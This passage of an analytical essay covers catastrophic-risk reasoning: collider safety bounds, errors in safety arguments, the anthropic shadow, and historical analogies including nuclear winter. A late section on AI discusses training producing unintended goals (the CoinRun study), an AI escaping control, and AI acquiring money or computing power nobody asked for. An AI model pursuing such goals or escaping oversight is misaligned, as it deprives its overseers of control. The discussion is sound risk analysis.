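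To judge whether the bound alone is reassuring, Kent asks whether people would accept the experiment if the risk were exactly that high. With a world population of about 6 billion, a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁸ means 120 expected deaths. He doubts that any government would have allowed RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. Because people are generally averse to risk, he argues, a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certain loss of the expected number. The weakest lunar bound, 10⁻⁵, allows for 60,000 expected deaths.

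Some of the physicists misjudged their own bounds. Dar and colleagues said their bound made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. But if the risk were at the bound, 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, a run of that length would have about a 63% chance of destroying the Earth. The first version of the Brookhaven review described a lunar bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", and the reviewers withdrew the phrase after Kent objected.

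Kent later suggested how they might have made this mistake. On their most cautious assumptions, if RHIC were almost certain to cause a disaster, cosmic rays should have made at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon's chance of surviving them all would be e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or practically zero. But if the risk at RHIC were 1 in 10,000, cosmic rays should have made only about one, and the Moon would have a 37% chance of surviving. The Moon's survival therefore rules out a near-certain disaster but is only weak evidence against a risk of 1 in 10,000. By the rule of three, a 95% bound on the risk would be about three times as high as the one in the review.

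A bound on risk needs to be lower when more lives are at stake. British policy on nuclear waste, as Kent reads it, does not accept more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing about five people. Applied to the whole of humanity, the same standard limits the risk of killing everyone to about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, or 10⁻²² if future generations count too. The bound for RHIC is about two million times higher than the 10⁻¹⁵ limit.

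Álvaro De Rújula, one of the physicists behind the supernova argument, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. The multiplication is a correct test of whether the bound alone is enough, but the result, 120, is not a forecast of deaths, because the theoretical arguments also count. Someone who is 99.9% sure that those arguments are right, and who trusts the bound if they are wrong, should expect at most 0.12 deaths. This calculation is a little too simple, because the bound depends on some of the same theory.

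Another objection to Kent's standard is that it ignores benefits. An experiment might lead to discoveries that save many lives, so a government could reasonably accept a risk above 10⁻¹⁵. Kent partly agrees, but points out that the risk would then be worth taking rather than negligible, and RHIC's supporters had not argued that it was worth taking.

Some officials at CERN and Brookhaven considered an "asteroid test", under which a new risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the chance of extinction by an asteroid, about 10⁻⁹ a year. Kent replies that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that everyone dies eventually. His objection seems right, although the comparison with asteroids helps people grasp how small the numbers are.

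### When the calculation itself may be wrong

A report that gives a risk of one in a billion really gives the risk on the condition that its argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write A for "the argument is sound", ¬A for "the argument is flawed" and X for the catastrophe:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|¬A) × P(¬A)

Suppose the report has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and that a catastrophe would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if the report were flawed. Then

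P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion. Out of a billion reports like this one, a million would be flawed, and about 1,000 of those would be followed by a catastrophe. Among the other 999 million, which are sound, there would be about one catastrophe. Almost all of the risk comes from the possibility of error, so a more precise calculation that lowered the report's figure to one in a trillion would barely change the total risk.

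Is 1 in 1,000 a reasonable chance of error? Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Serious errors do not always lead to retraction, so the true error rate may be higher. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, give the wrong dose about 1 to 2% of the time they administer a drug. Physicists probably make fewer mistakes in arithmetic, but the supernova argument has about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one would be about 0.3%.

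Errors can also lie in the model, as at Castle Bravo, or in the underlying theory. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin used the flow of heat through the Earth to estimate its age at 20 to 40 million years. His estimate was wrong because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat inside the Earth.

The other number, P(X|¬A), is the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, and it is much harder to estimate. Ord and colleagues say that few people would claim to have much idea of its value for the LHC. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, P(X|¬A) would still have to be below about 0.15%. Ord and colleagues think it would be overly bold to assume this without a substantial argument.

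But a flawed proof of safety is not a sign of danger. If an engineer makes a mistake in calculating whether a bridge can carry a bicycle, the bridge is still very unlikely to collapse. P(X|¬A) should reflect how dangerous the experiment would look without the safety argument. Suppose someone puts it at one in a billion because every known theory makes dangerous strangelets implausible. If the chance that the argument is flawed is 10⁻³, the second term is only 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻¹². A critic and a defender of the LHC can therefore agree about the error rate and still disagree greatly about the risk.

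A second argument can reduce the remaining doubt if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. Ord and colleagues describe a 2008 study that gave three successive arguments that black holes made at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) would not be dangerous. Black holes that small should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they could be dangerous at the LHC yet harmless when made by cosmic rays only if they lost their electric charge quickly, which is also unlikely. Even if they did lose it quickly, any that could consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed the white dwarfs and neutron stars (the dense remnants of dead stars) that astronomers still see. If each argument had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that all three were flawed would be one in a billion, but a mistake common to all three could make it much higher.

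One objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, because nobody can be certain that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that, without any mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to do so. This answer has the same form as Hansson's symmetry tests. It works for pencils but is less complete for colliders, for which physicists have described a mechanism.

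### A record that nobody could have seen

RHIC and the LHC both went into operation, and the Earth survived. Its survival adds almost no evidence that they are safe, because even if the risk had been 2 × 10⁻⁸, the Earth would have had a 99.999998% chance of surviving. The longer record of natural collisions seems far more informative, but an observation selection effect may distort it, because no one would be here to study the record if a collision had destroyed the Earth.

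This problem is most serious for vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its most stable state, and a violent enough collision might push it into a lower one. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. In 1983 the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees calculated that about 10⁴⁷ cosmic-ray collisions comparable to RHIC's had already happened in the part of the universe that could have affected us. Dividing RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions by that number gives a bound of 2 × 10⁻³⁶ on the chance that RHIC would cause vacuum decay. But if any of the earlier collisions had caused it, we would not exist, so we could only ever have observed that none did.

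Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) concluded in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that the Earth's survival proves very little. Even if vacuum decay sterilised a typical region of space every 10,000 years, any observers would find themselves in a region that had escaped so far. For strangelets and black holes, they recommended looking at objects whose destruction would not have killed us, such as the other planets and very old stars. The supernova argument already does this. This method can't work for vacuum decay, because we would see another star destroyed only at the moment the decay reached us.

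For that case, Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If catastrophes happen at random with an average wait of τ years, a region of space survives until time t with probability e^(−t/τ). With an average wait of a billion years, a region would be about 60 times as likely to last 5 billion years as 9.1 billion, so most observers would live on planets that formed much earlier than ours. Combining this with estimates of when habitable planets formed, they concluded with 99.9% confidence that the average wait is more than about a billion years. They also used the Brookhaven review's estimate that nature would trigger any such disaster at least 1,000 times as often as colliders would. They therefore put the risk from accelerators at no more than 10⁻¹² a year, which they called "reassuringly small".

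Kent replied in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* that the central step is wrong for most hazards. An asteroid can't destroy a planet that doesn't exist yet. Planets that form late and planets that form early have to survive equally long before observers evolve, so frequent asteroid strikes would reduce the number of observers on both in the same proportion. The Earth's late formation is therefore not evidence of how frequent the strikes are. The step would be valid only if a catastrophe before a planet formed prevented life there as effectively as one afterwards.

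This is a sound objection for asteroids, strangelets and black holes. But vacuum decay would destroy the space in which a planet might later have formed, so it seems to meet Kent's condition. It is also the only hazard for which Tegmark and Bostrom needed the formation date. Kent also objected that, on cautious assumptions, natural collisions might outnumber the dangerous ones in accelerators by a factor of only 10, which would weaken the bound to 10⁻¹⁰ a year. That matters more for strangelets than for vacuum decay, where natural collisions are far more numerous. Even 10⁻¹² a year is 1,000 times the limit he had derived from radiation policy.

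### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, extended the worry about missing records to natural disasters in general. In their example, a volcanic eruption as large as Toba's in Indonesia about 74,000 years ago has a 50% chance of happening during a million years of human evolution, and humans have a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 planets like the Earth, 500 have no eruption, and 50 of the other 500 still have people afterwards. So only 50 of the 550 planets with people, or 9%, have an eruption in their past, although the true chance of an eruption is 50%, or 5.5 times as high.

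If nobody could survive an eruption above a certain size, no observer would ever find evidence of one, however common they were. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that historical records deserve "no confidence" as a guide to events that would certainly cause human extinction. They expect this bias to be worst for poorly understood hazards whose rates we estimate mainly from the Earth's own record. Astronomers can partly avoid it for asteroids by counting the ones still in orbit.

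In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) argues that the record isn't biased in this way. Survivors do see fewer disasters than the true rate would suggest, but their survival is also evidence that disasters are rare, and according to Thomas the two effects cancel out. A man who has taken a pill from an unlabelled jar every day for a year has excellent evidence that most of the pills are harmless, even though he couldn't have observed his own death.

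The cancellation is easiest to see by counting. Suppose we don't know whether the Earth is a risky planet, where a huge eruption has a 50% chance of happening, or a quiet one, where it has a 5% chance. We consider the two equally likely, and people again have a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. These are 1,000 possible histories for each kind of planet:

| History | Risky planet | Quiet planet |
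|---|---|---|
| No eruption | 500 | 950 |
| Eruption with survivors | 50 | 5 |
| Eruption without survivors | 450 | 45 |

People who find no trace of an eruption are in one of the 1,450 histories in the first row. The planet is risky in 500 of these, so they should put the chance that theirs is risky at 500/1,450, or about 34%. The answer would be the same if eruptions were harmless, because the first row would not change. If people find that an eruption happened, the odds that their planet is risky are 50 to 5, or 10 to 1. If eruptions were harmless, the odds would be 500 to 50, which is also 10 to 1. How deadly eruptions are therefore doesn't affect what people can infer from the record about how often they happen.

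The shadow appears only if we leave out the evidence from survival. 91% of survivors on risky planets and 99.5% of survivors on quiet ones see a clean record. If we compare only these percentages, the probability of a risky planet falls from 50% to just 48%. But we would then be ignoring that 955 of the quiet histories have survivors and only 550 of the risky ones do.

The formula that Ćirković and colleagues give for a series of disasters has the same feature. If each of N periods has a chance α of a disaster, and each disaster has a chance β of killing everyone, the probability that observers exist and find k disasters in their past is

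C(N, k) × αᵏ × (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵏ × (1 − β)ᵏ

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to place k disasters in N periods. The part with α is the same as it would be for rainy days. The deadliness, β, appears only in a separate factor, so it does not affect which values of α fit the record best. If every value of α is equally likely at the start, the result is simply Laplace's rule of succession. A person who assigns a rate of zero to a disaster that has never happened is making a mistake, but they would make the same mistake about rain in a desert.

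The main remaining doubt concerns the many other planets in the universe. If a million men had each taken pills from a jar and a journalist interviewed only survivors, she could learn little about the pills from one survivor's good health. Perhaps humans should see themselves as like those survivors, since with enough planets, somebody somewhere is bound to survive by luck.

Lukas Finnveden tested this idea in a comment on *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Rose 2024), an online post about Thomas's paper. He imagined two planets on which the chance of extinction after the first period is either 50% or 10%. For someone alive in the second period, ordinary updating lowers the probability of the higher risk from 50% to 35.7%. If she instead reasons as if she were chosen at random from everyone who ever lives in her universe, which philosophers call the self-sampling assumption, she gets 38.5%.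 The difference is small, and another commenter attributed it to a separate puzzle about how many people will ever live.

To get a full shadow, she would have to compare herself only with people alive at the same stage of history, and not count anybody's having reached that stage as evidence. The commenters knew of nobody who had defended such a rule. Rose expected, with more than 80% confidence, to end up agreeing with Thomas entirely. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander conceded that the shadow depends on odd assumptions, but thought they might be no odder than those in other puzzles about observers. A forum discussion can't settle the question, but defenders of the shadow now need to state and justify the rule they rely on.

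If Thomas is right, Hut and Rees's bound on vacuum decay doesn't need the Earth's formation date to support it, though it still assumes that cosmic-ray collisions are enough like those at RHIC. Ord and colleagues had cited the neglect of observation selection as an example of a demonstrated flaw in the RHIC safety case that went unnoticed for the collider's first five years. On Thomas's account, that part of the safety case was sound and their correction was mistaken.

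## When does a historical analogy help to predict?

Physicists could use cosmic rays to judge the risk from a collider because both make nuclei collide, and Kent's doubts were mostly about the differences between the two. A historical analogy also depends on which causes the two cases share, though the cases match less closely.

### Shared features, known differences and the rest

In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid argued that it was "not unreasonable" to think other planets support life, because they resemble the Earth. They orbit the Sun, turn on an axis and obey gravity, and several have moons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) uses his argument to explain a scheme that the philosopher Mary Hesse published in 1966. Hesse lists the features of the two cases side by side in a table. The rows fall into three groups, named with terms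 from the economist John Maynard Keynes. The positive analogy consists of the features that both cases are known to share, and the negative analogy of the known differences. The neutral analogy covers the known features of the first case that nobody has yet checked in the second. The feature to be predicted, here life, starts in this group.

Counting the rows in each group doesn't show whether an analogy is good. "Has the same colour as" has the same logical properties among swans as "is the same length as" has among lines. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but nobody would conclude that lines of equal length do too. Hesse therefore requires a causal connection, within the past case, between the features it shares with the new case and the outcome. Reid's list does badly by this standard, because he had no reason to think that moons or gravity had produced life on Earth. Nobody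 in 1785 could check Mars for the features that matter more, such as liquid water.

She adds that the two cases must not differ in anything essential to the causes. Physicists once reasoned about heat by treating it as a fluid that flows from hot bodies to cold ones. The comparison was very useful until they found that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

For a forecaster, the three groups do different jobs. Imagine that a bridge collapses because its bolts came from a bad batch of steel, and that a second bridge has the same design and the same green paint. The paint is irrelevant. If the second bridge carries half as much traffic, that is a real difference and lowers the risk somewhat. Nobody has checked where its bolts came from. If there is a 60% chance that they came from the bad batch, a 30% chance of collapse within ten years if they did, and a 1% chance if they didn't, the risk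 is

0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 1% = 18.4%

An engineer who looks up the supplier will change this estimate to either 30% or 1%. So an analogy can be useful even when it gives a poor forecast, because people can use it to decide what to check next.

Hesse's causal requirement is a little too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the electricity in his laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and the noise it made. Sharp metal points attracted laboratory electricity, so he predicted that they would attract lightning too. He knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and the attraction to points, but he had seen them occur together many times, and a strong correlation can give a prediction some support when the cause is unknown. Someone arguing from a single historical case has no such correlation, because its features have been seen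 together only once, so they need to know what caused the outcome.

Franklin ended his list with "Let the experiment be made". He was claiming that his idea deserved a test, which is a weaker claim than that it was probably true. Many analogies support only the weaker claim, and some support neither. For example, one sceptic remarked that worrying about dangerous AI is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) quotes the reply that a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe there. Both comparisons make the speaker's opinion clear, but because nobody has settled Mars, they contain no evidence about how soon dangerous AI will arrive or how hard it will be to control.

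### The record of forecasts from analogies

When the United States Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, officials relied only on the record of Milford Haven, a British oil port they considered the most comparable site. Two researchers objected in 1986 that Milford Haven had not operated long enough to show that it was safe. Ten years later, the supertanker Sea Empress ran aground near the port and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

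*Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, a 2004 working paper by Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, reports their experiments on analogies. They suspected that people usually stop at the first analogy that supports what they already expect, and that a fixed procedure would produce better forecasts. To test this, they wrote short descriptions of eight real conflicts and disguised those that had already taken place. In one, a country threatened to bomb its upstream neighbour's new dam. Others concerned a hostile takeover, a nurses' pay dispute and artists who had occupied a gallery. Each description came with three to six possible outcomes.

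Some experts chose the outcome they expected. Others listed similar cases, noted the similarities and differences, rated how similar each case was from 0 to 10, and said which possible outcome it suggested. Green and Armstrong then used the outcome suggested by the expert's highest-rated case as the forecast, regardless of what the expert believed.

| Source of the forecast | Correct |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 28% |
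| Experts using unaided judgement | 32% |
| Structured analogies, all forecasts | 46% |
| Expert recalled one analogy | 38% |
| Expert recalled two or more | 56% |
| Two or more, with direct experience of the closest | 60% |

The published article, *Structured analogies for forecasting* (2007), reports the same main results. The procedure did better than unaided judgement in seven of the eight conflicts. Unaided experts scored low. In *The Ombudsman*, Green compared 106 forecasts by unaided experts with 169 by novices and found the experts little better.

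Experts who thought of a second analogy made more accurate forecasts, but the reason is unclear. The rule used only the analogy with the highest rating, so a second one affected the forecast only if it was rated above the first. When Green and Armstrong pooled all the analogies instead, accuracy fell to about 40%. Having two cases to choose from may let an expert discard a bad one. Alternatively, people who can think of two may know more about such conflicts, or some conflicts may have more precedents and be easier to predict. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the experts themselves determined how many analogies they had. Years of experience in managing conflicts did not improve the forecasts.

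The experts also tended to predict something other than what their own analogies implied. In the 22 cases where they did so, they were right 25% of the time. They would have been right 45% of the time if they had followed the analogies.

These results support looking for several cases and writing down the differences. They give less support for using analogies to predict catastrophes. Strikes and takeovers are common and involve similar people who want similar things, yet even in the best group, which had only 23 forecasts, four in ten were wrong. Nobody has direct experience of even one catastrophe in the sense used here, let alone two.

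Governments have used analogies for much larger decisions. Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, used declassified documents and interviews with senior officials to study how American leaders decided to fight in Vietnam in 1965. Three precedents mattered most. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France had let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, and war followed anyway. In Korea from 1950, American troops had saved the South from a communist invasion. At Dien Bien Phu in 1954, Vietnamese forces had defeated the French. Khong argues that the leaders used these precedents to work out what was happening and what to do, not only to justify decisions they had already made, and that the three can account for their choices.

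The Korean War was a better guide to how China might respond to the war in Vietnam than to whether America could win it. In both wars, a communist north was trying to take over a south that America supported, and China was next door. But the North Korean army had crossed a border in the open, where a conventional army could push it back, while much of the fighting in South Vietnam was against guerrillas who lived among the population. The condition that had made victory possible in South Korea was therefore largely missing. George Ball, the under secretary of state, pointed out such differences in 1964. China had sent troops into Korea when American forces approached its border, and this memory made the Johnson administration wary of provoking China again.

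People can correctly list the differences between two cases and still misjudge which ones affect the outcome. Ball preferred the French precedent, which turned out to be closer to the truth. Other officials answered that America was far stronger than France had been. They were right, but that difference mattered less than they thought if France had lost mainly because its enemy was willing to fight for longer.

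Khong concludes that policymakers often use analogies poorly, and offers a psychological explanation: they select precedents "on the basis of superficial similarities". Hornstein (2021) quotes this phrase in *Afghanistanization* and applies it to the Obama administration's comparisons between Afghanistan and Vietnam. A study of one war can't establish how often analogies fail, because it leaves out the decisions in which a precedent served leaders well. It does show that intelligent, well-staffed people with a great deal at stake can get the causes wrong, even when a colleague has put the objection in writing.

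### Nuclear winter

Physical analogies should be easier, because scientists can often measure the causes. Nuclear winter is a good test of this. In 1983 Carl Sagan and four colleagues calculated that smoke from cities burning after a large nuclear war could block enough sunlight to cool the interiors of continents to between −15 and −25 °C. Their model left out the heat stored in the oceans, and later models gave milder results for the same war. But scientists still use the idea, and now apply it to smaller wars too. In a scenario that Alan Robock, Brian Toon and others published in 2007, India and Pakistan explode 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs, 5 million tonnes of soot reach the upper atmosphere, and the world cools by about 1.25 °C on average. For a war between America and Russia that sends up 150 million tonnes, their model gave 7 or 8 °C of cooling.

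For a nuclear war to cause a nuclear winter, the bombs have to start fires, the fires have to make a lot of soot, and the soot has to rise above the weather, because rain washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. The soot then has to stay up for years and block enough sunlight to cool the ground. Nobody has seen all of this happen, so researchers look for past events that included one or two of these steps.

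Volcanoes are the best guide to the last of these, how much a loss of sunlight lowers temperatures. Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted in June 1991 and put well over 10 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, the layer above the weather, where it formed a haze of tiny droplets. The climate scientist James Hansen and his colleagues correctly forecast a cooling of about half a degree before most of it had happened. So climate models can predict how a given loss of sunlight affects temperatures. But volcanic haze reflects sunlight, while soot absorbs it and heats up. An eruption also blasts its material upwards, so Pinatubo provided no evidence about whether a burning city would send soot that high.

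The oil fires in Kuwait, which were already burning when the volcano erupted, were a test of the earlier steps. Iraqi forces had set fire to more than 600 wells as they retreated. In January 1991, before most of the fires, Sagan had warned that smoke from burning wells might rise high enough to disrupt farming across much of South Asia. He compared the danger to the 1815 eruption of Tambora, which led to crop failures in Europe and North America the following year. The physicist Fred Singer, who debated him on television, expected the smoke to stay at around 3,000 feet and rain to wash it out within days.

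Parts of the Gulf were as dark at noon as at night, and temperatures there fell by several degrees. Asia's harvests were unaffected. Singer was right that the damage would be regional, although much of the smoke rose several times higher than he had predicted. Sagan later acknowledged his mistake.

Peter Hobbs and Lawrence Radke led flights through the smoke from Kuwait's burning oil wells in the spring of 1991. They gave four reasons why it had little effect on the global climate: the fires produced fewer particles than people had expected, and the smoke was less black, did not rise far and did not last long. The wells emitted about 3,400 tonnes of soot a day. Even at that rate for all eight months of the fires, the total would have been less than a million tonnes. Hardly any of it reached the stratosphere, partly because Kuwait had hundreds of separate fires scattered over a desert, whereas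 in a firestorm many fires merge and the heat of a whole district drives a single column of air upwards.

The Kuwait fires were a poor test of nuclear winter, so the result is only weak evidence against it, though people who had presented them as a test could hardly dismiss the result afterwards. Nuclear winter depends on smoke reaching a great height, and fires at scattered wells don't lift it that far. A believer in the theory who had considered this should have expected much the same outcome as a sceptic. Researchers at the British Meteorological Office had modelled the plume in the spring of 1991, using satellite observations of its actual height, and predicted severe darkness nearby but no unusual change in the Asian monsoon. Sagan's error was about what kind of fire this was, and it shows how easily an expert can misjudge that.

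The next evidence came from wildfires in British Columbia, which in August 2017 grew so hot that they created thunderstorms that carried smoke up to about 12 km. Over the next two months the smoke climbed to 23 km with no fire beneath it, because its soot absorbed sunlight and warmed the surrounding air, which rose and took the smoke with it. In the 1980s, modellers had predicted that smoke from a nuclear war would rise this way, but nobody had then seen it happen on this scale. Smoke from the Australian fires of 2019–20 went even higher, with one patch about 1,000 km across reaching 35 km.

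This is much stronger evidence than Kuwait, because those observations would have been very unlikely if dark smoke didn't lift itself. The observations also helped correct the models. The Canadian smoke disappeared about 40% faster than a standard model implied, apparently because chemical reactions destroyed part of it. But that smoke contained only about 6,000 tonnes of soot (2% of roughly 300,000 tonnes), which is less than an eight-hundredth of what the hypothetical war between India and Pakistan is supposed to send up.

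The main dispute now is about the fires. In 2018 a group at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, simulated a burning urban area in detail and found that most of the soot stayed low, so the war would hardly change the climate. Robock, Toon and their colleagues objected that the simulated area contained too little to burn and that the simulation stopped too soon. In 2020 researchers at another weapons laboratory, Lawrence Livermore, found that the result depends heavily on how much fuel there is and how intensely it burns. There is much less disagreement that the cooling would be serious if the soot got high enough.

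The closest precedents for this step are the cities that burned in 1945, and their evidence is mixed. Hiroshima had a firestorm, but Nagasaki did not. American bombers also burned dozens of other Japanese cities that year, yet any cooling was too small to distinguish from ordinary variation in the climate. Those cities were largely wooden, while modern ones contain more concrete and more plastic. Researchers could narrow the disagreement by surveying how much combustible material today's likely targets hold. After four decades of work, natural analogues have confirmed the later steps fairly well but have not settled this early one, on which the size of the catastrophe depends.

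### Evolution and the training of AI

Analogies for AI have the same structure, but the causes are harder to measure. Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on the comparison with evolution, which rewarded our ancestors for leaving descendants but produced people who often use contraception. In Hesse's terms, the causal feature that evolution and AI training share is that both reward results regardless of the motives that produce them. The resulting motives may therefore match the rewarded result only in the conditions that shaped them.

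Barnett and colleagues object that evolution and gradient descent, the usual method of training an AI, act on different things. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains much less information than the brain and nothing of what an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts all the numbers that determine a network's behaviour, called its parameters. In their view, evolution is more like designing a learning algorithm and then leaving it to run, so they would expect its results to be hard to foresee. They think human learning is a closer parallel because it also directly changes the connections that produce behaviour. For example, a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

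This difference weakens the analogy considerably, but it doesn't remove the causal feature. Training can adjust every parameter, but only according to how the network performs on the examples it is given. If two sets of motives would lead to the same behaviour on all of those examples, the network's performance gives no reason to favour the right one. The comparison with children has another weakness, because a child is born with evolved social instincts and nobody knows whether an AI has anything equivalent. Medieval merchants had also learned that lending at interest was a sin, but they found many ways to do it under other names.

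An experiment can test whether a cause shared by evolution and AI training has the same effect in both. The evolution analogy predicts that an AI can learn a goal other than the intended one. In a 2022 study, researchers trained an AI to play a video game called CoinRun, in which the coin was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the AI often ran past it to the right-hand end. When they placed the coin at random in even a small share of the training levels, the AI went for it much more often. So the predicted problem does occur in networks even when training directly adjusts every parameter, and more varied training can reduce it.

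Similar tests on more capable systems could show whether the problem shrinks or grows as training becomes broader. The results would do much to settle whether the analogy is relevant to AI in general. But the tests couldn't cover a real opportunity to seize power over everyone, because developers can't include one in the training examples. Even if the analogy held completely, it would establish only that an AI's motives may differ from the intended ones. Humans are still fond of their children, so evolution's failure was partial, and the analogy can't be used to estimate how much an AI's motives would differ.

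### Nuclear weapons

Some comparisons of AI with nuclear weapons are meant to show how bad a catastrophe would be, and others to predict what will happen. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic papers on AI and existential risk, count such statements among the ways imagined futures of AI have already begun to influence policy. The ranking is a judgement about how bad the outcome would be. It contains no argument from what happened with nuclear weapons to what will happen with AI, so the history of the bomb should not count as evidence for it.

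The comparison with the Manhattan Project can also be used to predict that rivals will build dangerous AI quickly because each fears that the other will get there first. The cause common to both cases is the belief that the winner will gain a decisive advantage, combined with the difficulty of seeing what the other side is doing. Fear of losing can drive a race even when the rival is far behind. The Manhattan Project was racing to build the bomb before Germany did, but by late 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near having one.

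AI differs from nuclear weapons mainly in what governments can control. Inspectors can track the scarce plutonium or enriched uranium that a bomb needs. AI is software that private companies develop and earn money from every day, and anyone who obtains it can copy it. These differences probably make restraint harder than it was for nuclear weapons. The specialised chips that the largest AI systems require are a partial equivalent to uranium, since few companies can make them and large data centres are hard to hide. A warhead also stays where people put it, whereas an AI might escape everyone's control. Deterrence rests on the threat of retaliation against a known enemy, so it would do little to restrain an AI that had escaped.

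The nuclear record can support opposite forecasts. A pessimist can point to the tens of thousands of warheads that the two superpowers built, and an optimist to the treaties that later limited them and the absence of nuclear war since 1945. A forecaster therefore needs to know which causes of each outcome are present now, and can learn much of this by observation. For example, two governments could let inspectors try to verify what each other's data centres are doing, which would show whether the obstacle to trust is technical. If inspection worked and the two sides still raced, that would be evidence that they race because of what they expect to gain by winning, not because of secrecy.

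### The displacement of other species

The analogy with species that died out after humans arrived predicts that a more capable AI would displace people in the same way, but it is hard to identify which feature of humans caused the extinctions. Those who use the analogy usually say intelligence, but animals that aren't especially intelligent have done the same kind of damage. The brown tree snake reached the Pacific island of Guam around the middle of the twentieth century and wiped out most of its native forest birds, which had no defence against it. The common cause in such cases seems to be a newcomer that eats the residents or takes what they need, faster than they can adapt. If so, superior intelligence is neither necessary nor sufficient to make a newcomer deadly. Whether AI would be dangerous in this way depends on whether it would compete with people for land, energy and materials,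 and on whether anyone could stop it.

The main difference from the mammoths' situation is that people are making AI. Mammoths could not influence what humans wanted, inspect a human before birth or withhold its food. Developers at least try to choose an AI's goals, and present systems would stop working without people to run power stations, make chips and repair machines. A defender of the analogy will reply that the attempt to choose goals may fail, which is the point of the evolution analogy, and that robots may one day do the repairs. The mammoth and evolution analogies are therefore not independent evidence, because both would become much weaker if developers turned out to be good at choosing an AI's goals.

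Some of this will be visible in advance. Observers can watch whether AI systems start to acquire money and computing power that nobody asked them to acquire. Engineers can say how much of the supply chain for chips and electricity still needs human workers, and whether that share is falling. If AI came to depend on people as little as wolves do, the comparison would gain the most important feature it now lacks. But nobody can learn from these observations how an AI would treat people once it no longer needed them. Humans exterminated some species, ignored others and bred cattle in enormous numbers, and even the example of cattle is not reassuring.

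## Can small incidents and staged trials test a claim about a large catastrophe?

Some small events would strengthen or weaken an analogy for AI, such as a system acquiring money without being asked to. Nuclear regulators learn from small events by looking for precursors of a larger accident and estimating how likely the remaining steps were to follow.

### Near-accidents at nuclear reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used this method since 1979. A committee that reviewed Rasmussen's reactor study had recommended it the year before, and the accident at Three Mile Island made it urgent. American plants must report any failure of a safety function, and the NRC keeps inspectors at every site, so very few failures go unreported. Analysts place each serious event on an event tree, a diagram that starts from a fault and branches at every safety system depending on whether it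 works. They treat the parts that failed as certain to fail, leave the others at their usual failure rates, and add up the probabilities of the branches that end in a damaged core.

Suppose a storm cuts a nuclear plant off from the electricity grid. Each of the plant's two backup generators has an independent 1 in 50 chance of failing. If both fail, there is a 1 in 10 chance that the operators won't restore power in time to prevent core damage. The chance of core damage is then 1 in 25,000, or 1 in 500 if one generator was already broken when the storm arrived. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) generally defines an event as a precursor if this chance is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

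In its simplest form, the estimate for the whole industry adds up these chances:

estimated accident rate = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / reactor-years

Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, describes the first results. Reviewers read about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979, found 169 precursors and estimated the rate of severe core damage at 2.3 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year (about 1 in 435), which is 46 times Rasmussen's figure. The precursors of 1980 and 1981 were less serious, and the estimate fell to 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ (1 in 6,250).

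Later experience fits the second estimate much better. Weinberg counted 1,500 reactor-years without a melt after Three Mile Island. The chance of such a run was 3% at the first estimated rate and 79% at the second. But plants changed in many ways after the accident, so the first estimate may have been about right for the 1970s.

The NRC's list of significant precursors allows another rough check. The estimated probabilities that its 57 events would lead to a core melt add up to about 1.1 expected melts. American power reactors have had one since 1969, at Three Mile Island, which the list leaves out because the core was damaged. So the probabilities seem about the right size, though we can't confirm much more than that from a single accident.

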